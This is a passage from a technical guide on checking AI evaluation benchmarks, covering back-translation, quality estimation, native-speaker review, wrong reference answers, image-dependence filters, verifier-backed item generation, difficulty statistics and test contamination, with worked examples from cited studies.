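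A developer should check the English items before translating them, because correcting an item once in English takes far less work than correcting it again in every language. If strong models fail an item in both English and translation, the developer should first look for a mistake in the English, although the item may simply be hard.

### Back-translation

In back-translation, a second system translates the item back into English, and the developer compares the result with the original. This doesn't require anyone who reads the target language, and it would probably reveal the missing "not" in the question about the scouts.

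However, a bad translation can still match the original when translated back. *Faux* can mean "wrong" as well as "false", so back-translation could easily hide the French error. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated manuals, cites "tit for tat" as an early example of an idiom that came back intact despite a bad translation. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that a good translation can also come back wrong because the second system garbles it.

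Automatic back-translation scores can also be high for reasons other than translation quality. In *IndicDBBench*, Dawar, Karanth and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash translate English questions about databases into Indian languages. On one round-trip measure, these translations scored higher than professional translations of ordinary prose in four of five languages. Dawar and colleagues attribute this to the questions being repetitive and therefore easy to translate back. On another measure, Hindi items with obvious faults scored 80.2, compared with 75.8 for clean ones, because some of the faulty items still contained English instructions, which back-translation leaves unchanged.

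Newer translators may make back-translation less likely to hide errors. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions can carry an error through to the final English instead of repairing it, which makes the error visible. *INVAR-Agri* summarises research in which round-trip scores agree well with human ratings of whole translation systems but poorly with ratings of single sentences. In a study with physicians, though, back-translation revealed a critical error in a medication instruction more often than automatic quality estimation did. Back-translation therefore seems more useful for choosing a translator, or as something for a person to read, than for accepting individual items automatically.

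Translating a premise and its opposite separately is also an easy test for lost negations. If both produce the same text, at least one translation must be wrong. Wang and Hu (2026) ran this test on English premises in *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*. NLLB-3.3B, which Dash and colleagues used for their first drafts, gave identical Swahili for 113 of 710 pairs, compared with five in Spanish. A smaller NLLB model produced the same Swahili sentence for a refrigerator that causes ham to cook and one that doesn't.

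Wang and Hu then ran automatic checks on the 113 pairs, with thresholds that accepted at least 90% of a sample of human translations. One check translated the Swahili back into English and tested whether the result and the original implied each other. It accepted both translations in only three pairs. Another check, which compared LaBSE embeddings of the English and Swahili sentences, accepted both in 78. Embeddings mostly capture a sentence's topic, and both premises are about refrigerators and ham. The rate of identical translations is probably lower for ordinary sentences, since many of the premises contained unnatural strings such as "ham_to_cook". It isn't known how many correct translations of these premises the back-translation check would have rejected.

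### Automatic quality estimation

Developers often set a threshold for quality-estimation scores, like those in the Aya Vision work, and flag every translation below it for human review. Dawar and colleagues tested this method by having native speakers review the flagged translations mixed with a random sample of the others, so that the reviewers couldn't tell which were which. The speakers found that 37.7% of the flagged translations had changed the question, compared with 5.2% of the unflagged ones.

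The score is therefore informative, but the threshold misses most of the errors. In Hindi, it flagged 29 of 1,032 translations, and 11 of those were wrong. If 4% of the other 1,003 were also wrong, as in the random sample, the threshold missed about 40 errors and caught 11. In four of the five Indian languages, an estimated 76% to 89% of errors scored above the threshold.

Marathi was the exception because the threshold flagged 26% of its translations. Dawar and colleagues conclude that the scoring model rates Marathi too harshly, since leaving out the flagged questions barely changed the gap between English and Marathi scores. But the native speakers found that 37% of the flagged Marathi translations had changed the question, about the same share as in the other languages. That puts Marathi's estimated overall error rate at 12.7%, the highest of the five. A developer therefore can't tell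 from the flagged share alone whether the scorer is too harsh or the translations are poor, and needs native speakers to check a sample in each language.

Native speakers found small errors that greatly changed what the questions meant. In Marathi, a question about districts that grew maize became one about sorghum. A Bengali question asked for districts in ascending instead of descending order, so a request for the top ten would return the bottom ten. Both sentences are fluent and almost identical to correct ones, so a quality score may miss them. Reviewers can use the score to help decide what to read first, but they also need to read a random sample of the translations it passes.

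### Marking error spans

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework for recording what is wrong with a translation, which a single score doesn't show. Reviewers mark the exact span of words that is wrong and give each span a type and a severity. Thellmann and colleagues grouped the types into accuracy errors, such as mistranslations, omissions, additions and untranslated words, and fluency errors, such as bad grammar, misspellings and awkward phrasing. An error is major if it changes the meaning or could mislead the reader, and minor if the meaning stays largely the same.

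Professional translators and linguists marked 225 EU20 items this way, 25 in each of nine languages: German, Danish, French, Italian, Romanian, Estonian, Hungarian, Slovenian and Lithuanian. They also corrected each translation with as few changes as possible. Thellmann and colleagues then had four language models mark the same items, along with xCOMET-XXL, a quality-estimation model that can also mark spans. A model's span matched an expert's if the overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter span.

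They measured agreement with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's spans that match a human one) and recall $R$ (the share of human spans that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.55 and xCOMET-XXL 0.28. The other three models scored between 0.13 and 0.23. GPT-5.2's recall was 0.44, so it missed more than half of what the translators marked. Its F1 implies that roughly 70% of its marks matched the translators'. xCOMET-XXL had a recall of 0.32, but only about a quarter of its marks matched.

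It's hard to judge how good 0.55 is, because only one person marked each language. Two translators might not agree much better, since people can reasonably disagree about where an error starts and ends, or whether an awkward phrase is an error. GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovenian, but 25 items are too few to say much about either language.

The bigger limitation is that a marked error doesn't mean a broken item. The translators marked about six spans per item on average, so a developer who threw out every item with an error would have few left. A spelling mistake in the background story of a math problem is harmless, but a wrong preposition in the question can change the answer. For every major accuracy error, someone should check whether the reference answer is still correct.

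### Review by native speakers

Native speakers who review a translation need to see the English text and the reference answer. The MGSM problem in which "Tuesday" became "Thursday" reads well in German, so a reviewer who saw only the translation would not notice the change. Reviewers also need a precise question. Dawar and colleagues asked reviewers whether the translation still called for the same database query, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 91% to 98% of items, depending on the language. A third speaker decided the items on which they disagreed.

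Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, audited Icelandic benchmarks using broader categories. Three people with backgrounds in Icelandic linguistics and language technology sorted the sampled items into three groups: acceptable, flawed, and incorrect or severely flawed. In the machine-translated ARC set from EuroEval, a leaderboard project for European languages, they judged only 20% of the 112 sampled items acceptable and 37% severely flawed. One item in the full set consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times.

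In the Icelandic company Miðeind's own machine-translated version of ARC, 55% of the sampled items were acceptable and 7% were severely flawed. According to Ingimundarson and colleagues, both versions were translated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the difference must come from how the developers used the model or what they did with its output. Miðeind's version adapts names to Icelandic, for instance, but this wrongly changed Louis Pasteur to Louis Guðmundsson in a question about Pasteur's work.

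The labels covered bad Icelandic as well as factual mistakes, so the 20% figure, though alarming, doesn't mean that 80% of the items have a wrong reference answer. A model can often understand a clumsy sentence, and Ingimundarson and colleagues didn't measure the effect on scores. The reviewers agreed less on EuroEval's version than on Miðeind's (0.39 against 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and they knew that the sets were machine-translated.

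The audit also gives a reason not to rely on labels such as "human-translated". The Belebele paper describes its reading-comprehension benchmark as the work of fluent experts who did not use machine translation. But in one Icelandic item, the correct option, the country Turkey, is translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation anyway. By contrast, they found no severely flawed items in their sample of the Icelandic Winogrande, which people had translated and adapted.

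### What translation errors do to scores

Thellmann and colleagues estimated how much translation errors lower accuracy by comparing eight models' answers to translated items with and without marked errors. The data covered 651 item–language pairs from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. Their regression controlled for whether the model had solved the English original, whether that original had faults, and differences between languages, benchmarks and models.

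A translation error was associated with a drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, depending on which language model marked the errors. For items that a model had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. Faults in the English text were associated with a smaller drop of about 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

The drop of 6 to 8 points is per affected item, not across the benchmark. GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in 63% of the translated cases, and its estimate for each was 6.76 points. Suppose a translated benchmark has 1,000 items, 630 of them with errors, and a model gets 70% of the clean ones right. On the affected items it would get about 63.2%, so its overall score would be

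$$0.37 \times 70\% + 0.63 \times 63.2\% \approx 65.7\%.$$

The benchmark score falls by about 4.3 points, or 43 correct answers. If only 100 items had errors, the score would fall by 0.7 points. Someone who mistook the per-item drop for the overall drop would correct the score to 72.5%, which is too high.

The 4.3-point figure is uncertain. When Thellmann and colleagues used the regression to predict each model's score without translation errors, the gain was only 2.0 to 2.5 points with GPT-5.2's marks, with margins of error that included zero, and 3.6 to 4.6 points with Mistral-Large's. Text that is hard to translate may also be hard to answer for other reasons, and the regression can't rule this out.

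### Why rankings change less

Thellmann and colleagues found that removing translation errors would leave the ranking of the eight models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation close to 1, and they describe the errors as a roughly uniform penalty. Their method made this result almost inevitable, because the regression applies a single coefficient for translation errors to all the models, so removing the errors raises every predicted score by a similar amount. A uniform penalty is still plausible, since every model gets the same mistranslated questions.

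The MGSM corrections are better evidence because models answered the corrected questions. Peter and colleagues tested 11 models in Japanese, and with the same method of extracting answers, every model scored between 6.4 and 9.6 points higher on the corrected set. Only two of the 55 pairs of models changed order. A developer could therefore have used the faulty set to find the best model in Japanese, unless the leading models' scores were very close.

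Errors in the questions and scoring distort comparisons between languages much more. GPT-5 originally scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Ten points of that 17.6-point gap came from software that misread French number formats. After Peter and colleagues fixed this and corrected the questions, the scores rose to 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French.

Their correction procedure makes this result more likely, though. They looked for translated questions that most strong models failed, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and repeated this or reworded the English until models could solve them. That removes translation errors, but it could also remove questions that were correct but harder for models in that language. It also misses errors that don't prevent models from solving the question. Most models solved the "Thursday" problem despite its mistake, which the team found only by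 reading it.

### A pipeline for better translations

Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, tried to prevent errors instead of finding them afterwards. They translated four English benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande) into eight languages spoken in Eastern and Southern Europe, from Estonian to Greek, although not all of their comparisons cover all eight. The model translates each question together with its answer options, because separate translation can produce options that no longer fit the sentence. The pipeline offers four methods:

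- Self-check: the model translates once and can then review its own work in a new conversation.
- Best-of-N: the model writes several translations, scores each from 1 to 10, and keeps the best.
- Universal Self-Improvement: the model combines the good parts of several translations into one. With five candidates, this takes six model calls.
- T-RANK: the model ranks the candidates over several rounds, with each candidate appearing once in every position, then corrects the winner. With five candidates, this takes 11 calls.

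T-RANK rotates the candidates because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. When Yukhymenko and colleagues looked at the rankings of MMLU translations, the candidate in second position still had an average rank of 2.06, compared with 3.93 for the one in fifth.

On a standard test of English–Ukrainian translation, self-checking lowered the quality score from 0.827 to 0.821, while the other three methods raised it to about 0.84. Gemini 2.5 Flash also compared the new Ukrainian MMLU with Global-MMLU, an existing version, and rated the new translation better for 62% of items and the old one better for 14%.

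On average, four small models then scored higher on the new version of each benchmark than on the existing one, by 3.42 percentage points on Winogrande, 2.35 on ARC, 1.63 on HellaSwag and 0.94 on MMLU. Yukhymenko and colleagues treat these gains as evidence of better translation. That's plausible, and their size is consistent with the losses Thellmann and colleagues estimated, but a translation that accidentally made the questions easier would raise scores too.

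In one Winogrande item, people worry that wine will ruin a bed and a blanket, but one of them isn't ruined, and the model has to choose which. Ukrainian past-tense verbs agree with the gender of their subject. An existing translation used the neuter form, which fits "bed" but not "blanket", so a model could find the answer from grammar alone. The new version gives all the possible endings in brackets. Removing such clues should lower scores, so the average gain on Winogrande must have other causes, unless the old grammar often matched the wrong option.

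Human translators still did better in at least one case. All four models scored 0.7 to 3.5 points higher on a professional Bulgarian translation of Winogrande than on the automatic one.

### Whether better translators are enough

Yukhymenko and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Current models are much stronger, so they should make far fewer plain mistakes, such as changing C.E. to B.C.E. or translating a country's name as the word for a bird. Translations of cultural terms may take longer to improve. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested models on passages from novels and found that translation quality generally rose with model size. But the models sometimes mistranslated cultural terms whose meaning they had learned.

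Better translators also keep the subject matter of the English original, as with the restaurant tip. One ARC question is about why Nevada gets so little rain. That is an odd question for an Icelandic school, but MQM reviewers would have no error to mark in a correct translation.

A correct translation can also change how hard an item is. The English question "What does a seismometer measure?" tests whether a model knows the word. The Icelandic for seismometer is *jarðskjálftamælir*, literally "earthquake meter", so the translated question contains the answer. The translator could avoid this only by using a word no Icelander would use. Similarly, the bracketed verb endings in the Ukrainian item restore the difficulty, but nobody writes that way.

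Items that become easier in translation are less likely to be noticed. Peter and colleagues searched for questions that strong models failed in translation, which can't find a question whose translation gives the answer away. A developer should also list the items that models solve in translation but fail in English, and have a native speaker read them.

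## Checking answers, difficulty and dependence on the image

A bad translation is only one reason a good model can fail an item. Suppose the railway company's assistant fails an item about a child's fare. The journey may cross several fare zones, which makes the item hard. The reference answer may be wrong. Or the question may leave out the child's age, even though the fare depends on it. The score is zero in every case, but the company should keep a hard item, correct a wrong reference answer and rewrite an ambiguous question.

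### How wrong reference answers limit scores

If a share $e$ of a closed test's reference answers is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly still loses those items, so it scores about $1-e$. With 50 wrong answers among 1,000 items, a perfect model gets 95%. For any model, let $a$ be its accuracy on the sound items and $g$ the share of the wrong reference answers that it happens to match. Its score is

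$$(1-e)\,a + e\,g,$$

and a perfect model has $a=1$ and $g=0$.

Credit for matching wrong reference answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10% of the reference answers are wrong, and on the remaining items model A gets 95% right and model B gets 92%. If A matches none of the wrong answers and B matches 40% of them, perhaps because B makes the same mistakes as the generator, A scores 85.5% and B scores 86.8%.

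*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates that nearly one in ten labels is wrong or ambiguous in POPE, a yes/no test of whether an object appears in a picture. Two models that score 91% and 93% on POPE may therefore differ mainly in how often they match the bad labels.

The developer can estimate the ceiling of a new test by having people check the answers to a random sample of items. If they find ten wrong answers in 200 items, the best estimate of $e$ is 5%. The true share could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%, so a perfect model might score between 91% and 97%.

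### Four questions about each picture

The most detailed study of how the writing of image questions affects scores is by Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* They took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each one. The four variants differ in what the generator received:

- Question-Guided: the image and its original question, to rewrite into a harder one.
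- Subquestion-Guided: the image and several simple questions about what it shows, to combine into one.
- Multi-Signal: the image, the original question, simple questions from a step-by-step chat, and a summary of that chat.
- Vision-Grounded: the image alone.

Because the pictures stay the same, any difference in scores between variants must come from the questions and their answers. Two or three people reviewed each generated answer and corrected it if necessary. Eleven models then answered all the questions, and a judge, Qwen3-14B, compared each response with the reference answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the difficulty of the questions from 1 to 5.

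| Question | Average accuracy of the 11 models | Rated difficulty | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9% | 2.50 | – |
| Multi-Signal | 44.8% | 3.77 | 11.9% |
| Subquestion-Guided | 40.6% | 3.64 | 11.7% |
| Question-Guided | 33.0% | 3.76 | 21.9% |
| Vision-Grounded | 25.0% | 4.07 | 42.8% |

Singla and colleagues then removed the images and reran the six smaller open models. Accuracy fell to 1–9% on the generated questions, and from 40–69% to 5–9% on the original ones. They conclude that the questions require the image. They also attribute the low scores on the generated questions to "textual priors", meaning that models rely on a question's wording and on memorised knowledge instead of the image.

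The no-image results support the claim that the questions require the image, at least for these six models. But they count against the explanation that scores are low because models can no longer answer without looking at the image. Phi-4 Multimodal scored 49.8% on the original questions and 10.0% on the Vision-Grounded ones. Without the image, it scored only 5.2% on the original questions, so answering without looking can account for about five points of the almost 40-point drop. Most of the drop must have another cause, and the obvious candidates are harder or worse questions.

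The difficulty ratings don't distinguish hard questions from ambiguous ones. The rating prompt defines difficulty as how likely a model is to fail, with 5 for questions that a model will very probably answer incorrectly, so an ambiguous question deserves a 5 as much as a hard one does. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings aren't fully independent of the accuracies. The ratings also didn't predict accuracy very well. Claude gave Multi-Signal and Question-Guided questions almost the same average rating, but models scored about 12 points higher on the Multi-Signal ones.

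More worryingly, reviewers changed 231 of the 540 Vision-Grounded answers. If all of those answers were wrong, a perfect model would have scored only about 57% against the unreviewed answers. The study treats the high correction rate as a sign of difficulty, but vague questions would also lead to many corrections, and correcting the answers would leave those questions vague.

The reviewers' agreement makes the 42.8% figure hard to interpret. They marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and on Vision-Grounded items their marks agreed 98.3% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86. Alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, here 1.7%, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. $D_e$ must therefore have been about 12%, as it would be if reviewers had marked only 6% or 7% of the answers as incorrect. If they had marked 42.8% as incorrect, alpha would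 be about 0.97. Perhaps many of the changes were edits to answers that reviewers had accepted, or the two figures come from different sets of judgments.

Singla and colleagues also tested whether the questions were answerable by adding worked examples to the prompt. When models saw the simple questions behind a Subquestion-Guided item and their answers, accuracy rose by 18 points. But those answers contain pieces of the final answer, and the experiment left out the Vision-Grounded questions. A training experiment gives somewhat better evidence that the Vision-Grounded questions are answerable. After Qwen3.5-4B trained on 440 of the images, its Vision-Grounded accuracy on the other 100 rose from 21.5% to 39.3%, which would be unlikely if most of the questions were nonsense. Some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format.

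The study's summary also wrongly reports that open models score 10–16% on Vision-Grounded questions and proprietary models 27–38%. In the full results, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, has the highest score of all eleven models, at 42.0%. The 38.4% at the top of the "proprietary" range belongs to Qwen3.5-397B, whose weights are also public. The gap is between five weak models and the other six, rather than between open and proprietary models.

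Even the lead of Qwen3.5-9B is uncertain. The study's scores for its six categories add up to 259 correct answers out of 540 for Qwen3.5-9B (48.0%) and 294 for Qwen3.5-397B (54.4%), putting the larger model ahead. By the same count, GPT-5 mini did slightly better on Vision-Grounded questions than on Question-Guided ones, although the study calls Vision-Grounded the hardest variant for every model. The figures for the five weak models are consistent. These models scored 29–38% on Multi-Signal questions and 10–16% on Vision-Grounded questions about the same pictures, so the meta prompt clearly affected how often they failed.

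### Removing the image

A developer can turn the no-image test into a filter by deleting every item that models solve from the text alone. *DatBench* (2026), which cleans up 33 existing image datasets, gives examples of items this filter removes. "How many stages are in the development of a mosquito?" needs only general knowledge. Another question asks how many times Mary writes the digit 2 in the numbers from 1 to 30, which needs only arithmetic. A third asks for the colour of a toilet, and white is a safe guess. The filter removed 72% of the items in the collection's category of general questions.

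The wording of a question can also hint at the answer. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) cites a question that asks what is unusual about a rose's colour, which steers a model away from red even without the image.

The threshold for deleting an item has to allow for guessing. The *DatBench* team ran 27 models without images. For open-ended questions, it deleted an item if even one model got it right, because nobody is likely to guess a free-form answer. The same rule would empty a multiple-choice test. If 27 models guess at random among four options, the chance that at least one is right is

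$$1-0.75^{27}\approx 99.96\%,$$

and about seven will be right on average. The team therefore set higher thresholds for multiple choice and for counting questions, whose answers are mostly small numbers.

A low score without the image can also mean that the model declined to guess. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on the 1,500 items of MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark whose creators had already removed questions that models could solve from text. GPT-5 nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the items without the images and 10.3% with them. Refusals may also have lowered the no-image scores that Singla and colleagues report. Some of their images come from AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and *MMGist* (2026) reports that text-only models get 66.7% of AI2D right. Different question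 formats and models could explain part of the gap between these results. A developer should tell the model to guess when it has no image, and count refusals separately.

An item that models answer equally well with and without the image isn't necessarily solvable from text. Degtiarev and colleagues found 303 such items in MMStar. All three models were wrong both times on 164 of them, and all three were right without the image on only 26. Chance would also make many items score the same with and without the image. When the team shuffled the no-image results across items, 17.0% of items still did, compared with 20.2% in the real data, so only the 3.2-point difference is evidence of a problem with the benchmark.

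The no-image test can also delete a sound item. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes questions such as what is inside a closed box, for which the correct option is "unknown". A model without the picture would probably choose "unknown" too. But these questions test whether a model given the picture chooses "unknown" when the picture doesn't show the answer, and a no-image run can't measure that.

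The developer of a multilingual test should repeat the no-image run after translation, because a translated word can give away the answer, as the Icelandic "earthquake meter" does. In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) built a test in English, standard Arabic and two Arabic dialects from pictures of 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They deleted questions that both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered without the picture, but seem to have done so only in English.

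Their human check shows that image dependence has little to do with correctness. Pairs of reviewers agreed 99.6% of the time on whether a statement required the picture, but only 77.5% on whether the picture supported it. Many of the disagreements concerned fine cultural distinctions, which the benchmark is meant to test.

### Agreement between solvers

To find wrong reference answers, a developer can have several models solve each item, or one model solve it several times, and keep the item only if enough of the answers match the stored one. Suppose the rule is at least six matches in ten attempts. The number of items that survive depends on how likely a single attempt is to match:

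| Kind of item | Chance that one attempt matches | Items kept out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct reference answer | 90% | almost 100 |
| Medium, correct reference answer | 50% | 38 |
| Hard, correct reference answer | 20% | fewer than 1 |
| Wrong reference answer, common mistake | 70% | 85 |

The filter removes nearly all the hard valid items and keeps most of the items whose stored answer is a popular mistake. A stricter rule removes more of the items with mistaken answers, but also more of the medium-difficulty items.

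Models often make the same mistakes. When two of the models that Degtiarev and colleagues tested were both wrong on an MMStar item, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after shuffling. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) uses finance questions to examine a filter that accepts items on which a model's answers are consistent. The filter accepted 89.7% of the items, and these contained 60% of all the errors, so it lowered the error rate by only about a third.

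Agreement is least useful on the hardest items. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports on a group of 36 graduate-level science questions that GPT-4.1 mini answered correctly about 5% of the time. Taking a majority vote over many attempts lowered accuracy by five points, because the most common answer was nearly always wrong.

The opposite policy, keeping the items that models fail, fills a test with broken items. In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had one model write variations on competition mathematics problems and another try each of them 16 times. Problems with lower success rates were more likely to be invalid. When the first model wrote new problems based on the hardest ones, invalid problems tended to lead to more invalid problems. The study probably exaggerates the link between difficulty and invalidity, because it counted a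 problem as valid only if Gemini 2.5 Flash arrived at the stored answer. A sound problem that was too hard for Gemini therefore counted as invalid.

Disagreement is therefore a good reason to read an item before deciding whether to delete it. *DatBench* sent the items that all 27 models failed to GPT-5.2, which was given the reference answer and checked for errors, ambiguity and pictures too blurry to read. This removed 42% of the spatial-reasoning items, mostly because of low resolution, and 24% of MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions. The paper acknowledges that the judge may have thrown out some valid hard items. The procedure also misses any wrong reference answer that at least one of the 27 models matched, because GPT-5.2 never saw those items.

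In the *SABRE* pipeline, by contrast, people review every item that a model fails. They can correct the question or the answer, or repair part of the image. If the budget doesn't cover reviewing every failed item, reviewers should start with those on which several models agree on an answer that differs from the stored one. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 such items in MMStar, or 8.9%. As with translations, reviewers should also read a random sample of the items that passed.

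### Letting a program check the answer

A program can verify some answers without solving the problem or taking a vote. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, use integrals. Finding an integral can take ingenuity, but checking one only takes differentiation, which follows fixed rules. In one of their examples, the generator receives the function $-1/x$ and turns it into this problem:

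$$\int \frac{\sin(\ln|x|)-\cos(\ln|x|)}{x^2}\,dx$$

The answer is $-\sin(\ln|x|)/x$, the original function multiplied by $\sin(\ln|x|)$. Differentiating it gives the integrand, so the program accepts the pair whether or not any model can solve the integral.

This makes it possible to measure what a filter based on agreement would lose. Lai and colleagues ran a solver model ten times on each generated integral. Valid problems that the solver never got right made up 4.6%, 7.0% and 8.7% of the generator's output over three rounds of training. A competing method, R-Zero, takes the solver's most common answer as the reference, so it can never keep such a problem with its correct answer.

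*RLVE* (2025) describes a similar shortcut for Sudoku, in which filling in a complete grid and then hiding some of the cells guarantees that the puzzle has a solution. The puzzle may have more than one, so *BeyondBench* (2025) uses a solver to list every valid solution, and a model gets credit for any of them.

For image questions, the developer can draw a chart from a table and compute the answer from the same table. MMBench-Live's verifier attempts something similar with photographs, but its tools can misread the picture. Programs also can't check a question's wording. If the railway company computes a fare from its own price list, the fare will be right for the journey the program priced, but someone still has to confirm that the question describes that journey.

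### Estimating difficulty from results

Generators are poor at hitting a requested level of difficulty, so developers usually estimate an item's difficulty afterwards from how many models fail it. This only makes sense once the answer has passed a separate check. Even then, the estimate depends on which models are tested, since an item that nine out of ten small models fail may be trivial for a large one.

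The failure rate also ignores which models fail. The *DatBench* team therefore calculates the point-biserial correlation, which shows whether the models that solve an item are also the better ones overall:

$$r=\frac{M_1-M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $M_1$ is the average overall score of the models that solved the item, $M_0$ the average for those that failed it, $s$ the standard deviation of all the models' overall scores, and $p$ the share of models that solved it. Suppose four models score 80, 70, 50 and 40 overall. If only the best two solve an item, $r$ is 0.95. If only the worst two solve it, $r$ is −0.95, and the item needs checking. The usual explanation is that the reference answer is plausible but wrong, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes in describing filters for web-search questions.

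In a multilingual test, these items may not be faulty. A small model trained mainly on Icelandic may correctly answer questions about Iceland that a much stronger model gets wrong, so the developer should calculate $r$ separately for each language and read the items before deleting them.

If every model fails an item, $r$ is undefined, because it requires at least one model that solved the item. Selecting items by $r$ therefore discards those needed to test future models. *DatBench* reserves up to 20% of each test for items that all its models failed but GPT-5.2 confirmed as correct.

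Choosing items by one model's failures also distorts that model's score. Lan and colleagues kept only candidates that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong, and they stress that this shows the items are difficult, not that they are valid. Gemini scored 22.3% on the finished test, compared with 60–90% on five existing tests of similar weaknesses. The other five models scored between 17.8% and 31.3%, so the items were hard for them too.

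Gemini scored 22.3%, which is surprisingly high because it had supposedly failed every item already. On pictures of objects made of the wrong material, such as a furry mug, it scored 52%. Some of its original failures probably came from faulty pictures or answers that the reviewers then fixed. If so, the raw failures would have been a poor measure of difficulty.

In a few subjects, difficulty can be measured without relying on language models. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) deals with optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of buses on each route. Standard software solves these problems and reports how much work each one took. This measure doesn't change as language models improve, but problems that take the software more work may not be harder for a language model.

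### Writing items beyond the generator's ability

A generator can easily write a question that it can't answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the Vision-Grounded questions but answered only 36% or 52% of them correctly, depending on which of the study's results one uses. It needs help with the reference answers, and in that study people provided that help.

A generator can also learn to write valid, difficult integrals without help from people. Lai and colleagues trained a generator with four billion parameters, rewarding it for problems that passed the differentiation check and that a solver of the same size failed. In the first round, the share of valid problems rose from 31% to 76%, while the solver's success rate on the valid ones fell from 36% to 18%. Problems that the solver had failed ten times out of ten were also challenging for related models of up to 32 billion parameters. About a quarter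 of the generator's output was still invalid after that round, and it never became reliable enough to use without the checking program.

Their results for general mathematics are weaker evidence. Differentiation can't check a geometry problem, so DeepSeek V3.2 did the checking during the generator's training. It is a much larger model than the generator, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can vouch for its own hardest items. One of the published examples isn't even hard. The original problem gives the values of two expressions about a triangle's angles and asks for a third:

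$$\tan\frac{A-B}{2}\,\tan\frac{C}{2}=\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

This identity holds in every triangle with sides $a$ and $b$ opposite the angles $A$ and $B$. In the original, the solver must work out the ratio of the sides from the two given values. The "harder" version adds the ratio itself, $a/13=b/15$, so the answer is $-2/28$, or $-1/14$. The new version counted as a challenge because the small solver failed every attempt, but anyone who knows the identity will find it easier than the original.

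It is less clear whether a model can check answers that it couldn't have produced. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved very difficult mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own solutions. They agreed with human experts on more steps than they had got right. But a model that approved every step would agree with the experts on exactly the steps it had got right, so the result shows only that the checking was better than approving everything.

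Another option is to build a hard item out of easy parts. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) presents a framework that does this for word problems, questions about documents and programming tasks, and describes the parts as independently verifiable. If a word problem has eight steps and a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it will solve the whole problem with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%. A generator of the same ability can still supply the correct answer if something checks each step as it is added. These items are hard because they are long, so they are better at testing whether a model can avoid slips than whether it can come up with a difficult idea.

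None of these methods can determine which festival a photograph shows or whether a Swahili reply to a complaint sounds polite. For such questions, the developer still needs local sources or people who know the answer.

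## Contamination of prompts that were newly written

Contamination is a target model's earlier exposure to test items or close equivalents, which inflates its score. Newly generated items can be contaminated too, because the generator may reword an existing question that the model was exposed to. This can happen even when an item has a correct answer, suitable difficulty and an image that it requires.

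### How a new item can already be familiar

The generator may reproduce a question it has memorised. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) searched CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote for training other models. They found rephrased versions of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known programming test. GPT-3.5 may have memorised those problems or independently written the same common exercises, but either would affect a test in the same way.

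CodeAlpaca also illustrates a second risk, that the target model may have trained on the generator's output. Many developers train smaller models on text from stronger ones. Generators repeat the same few ideas, so a test from the same generator will probably include near copies of some training examples.

A target model may also have been trained on the source material for a new prompt. Pombal and colleagues wrote their vision-language items for pictures from the validation set of TextVQA, a public dataset of questions about text in photographs. If a target model was trained on TextVQA, its training data already paired the picture with another question, and both questions may have the same answer, such as the words on a sign.

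Finally, the test may leak after release. Pombal and colleagues published all their benchmarks, so the web data used to train later models may include them. The company behind a closed model receives even unpublished items when someone tests the model on them.

### Learning the kind of question

A model can also gain from training on questions that only resemble those in the test. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates. A semantic duplicate is a training example that poses the same task as a test item in different words, or a broader task that includes it. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from CodeForces, a programming-competition site.

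The MBPP figure is less serious than it sounds. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that any large collection of code will include. A generator asked for basic Python questions would write the same exercise without having memorised anything.

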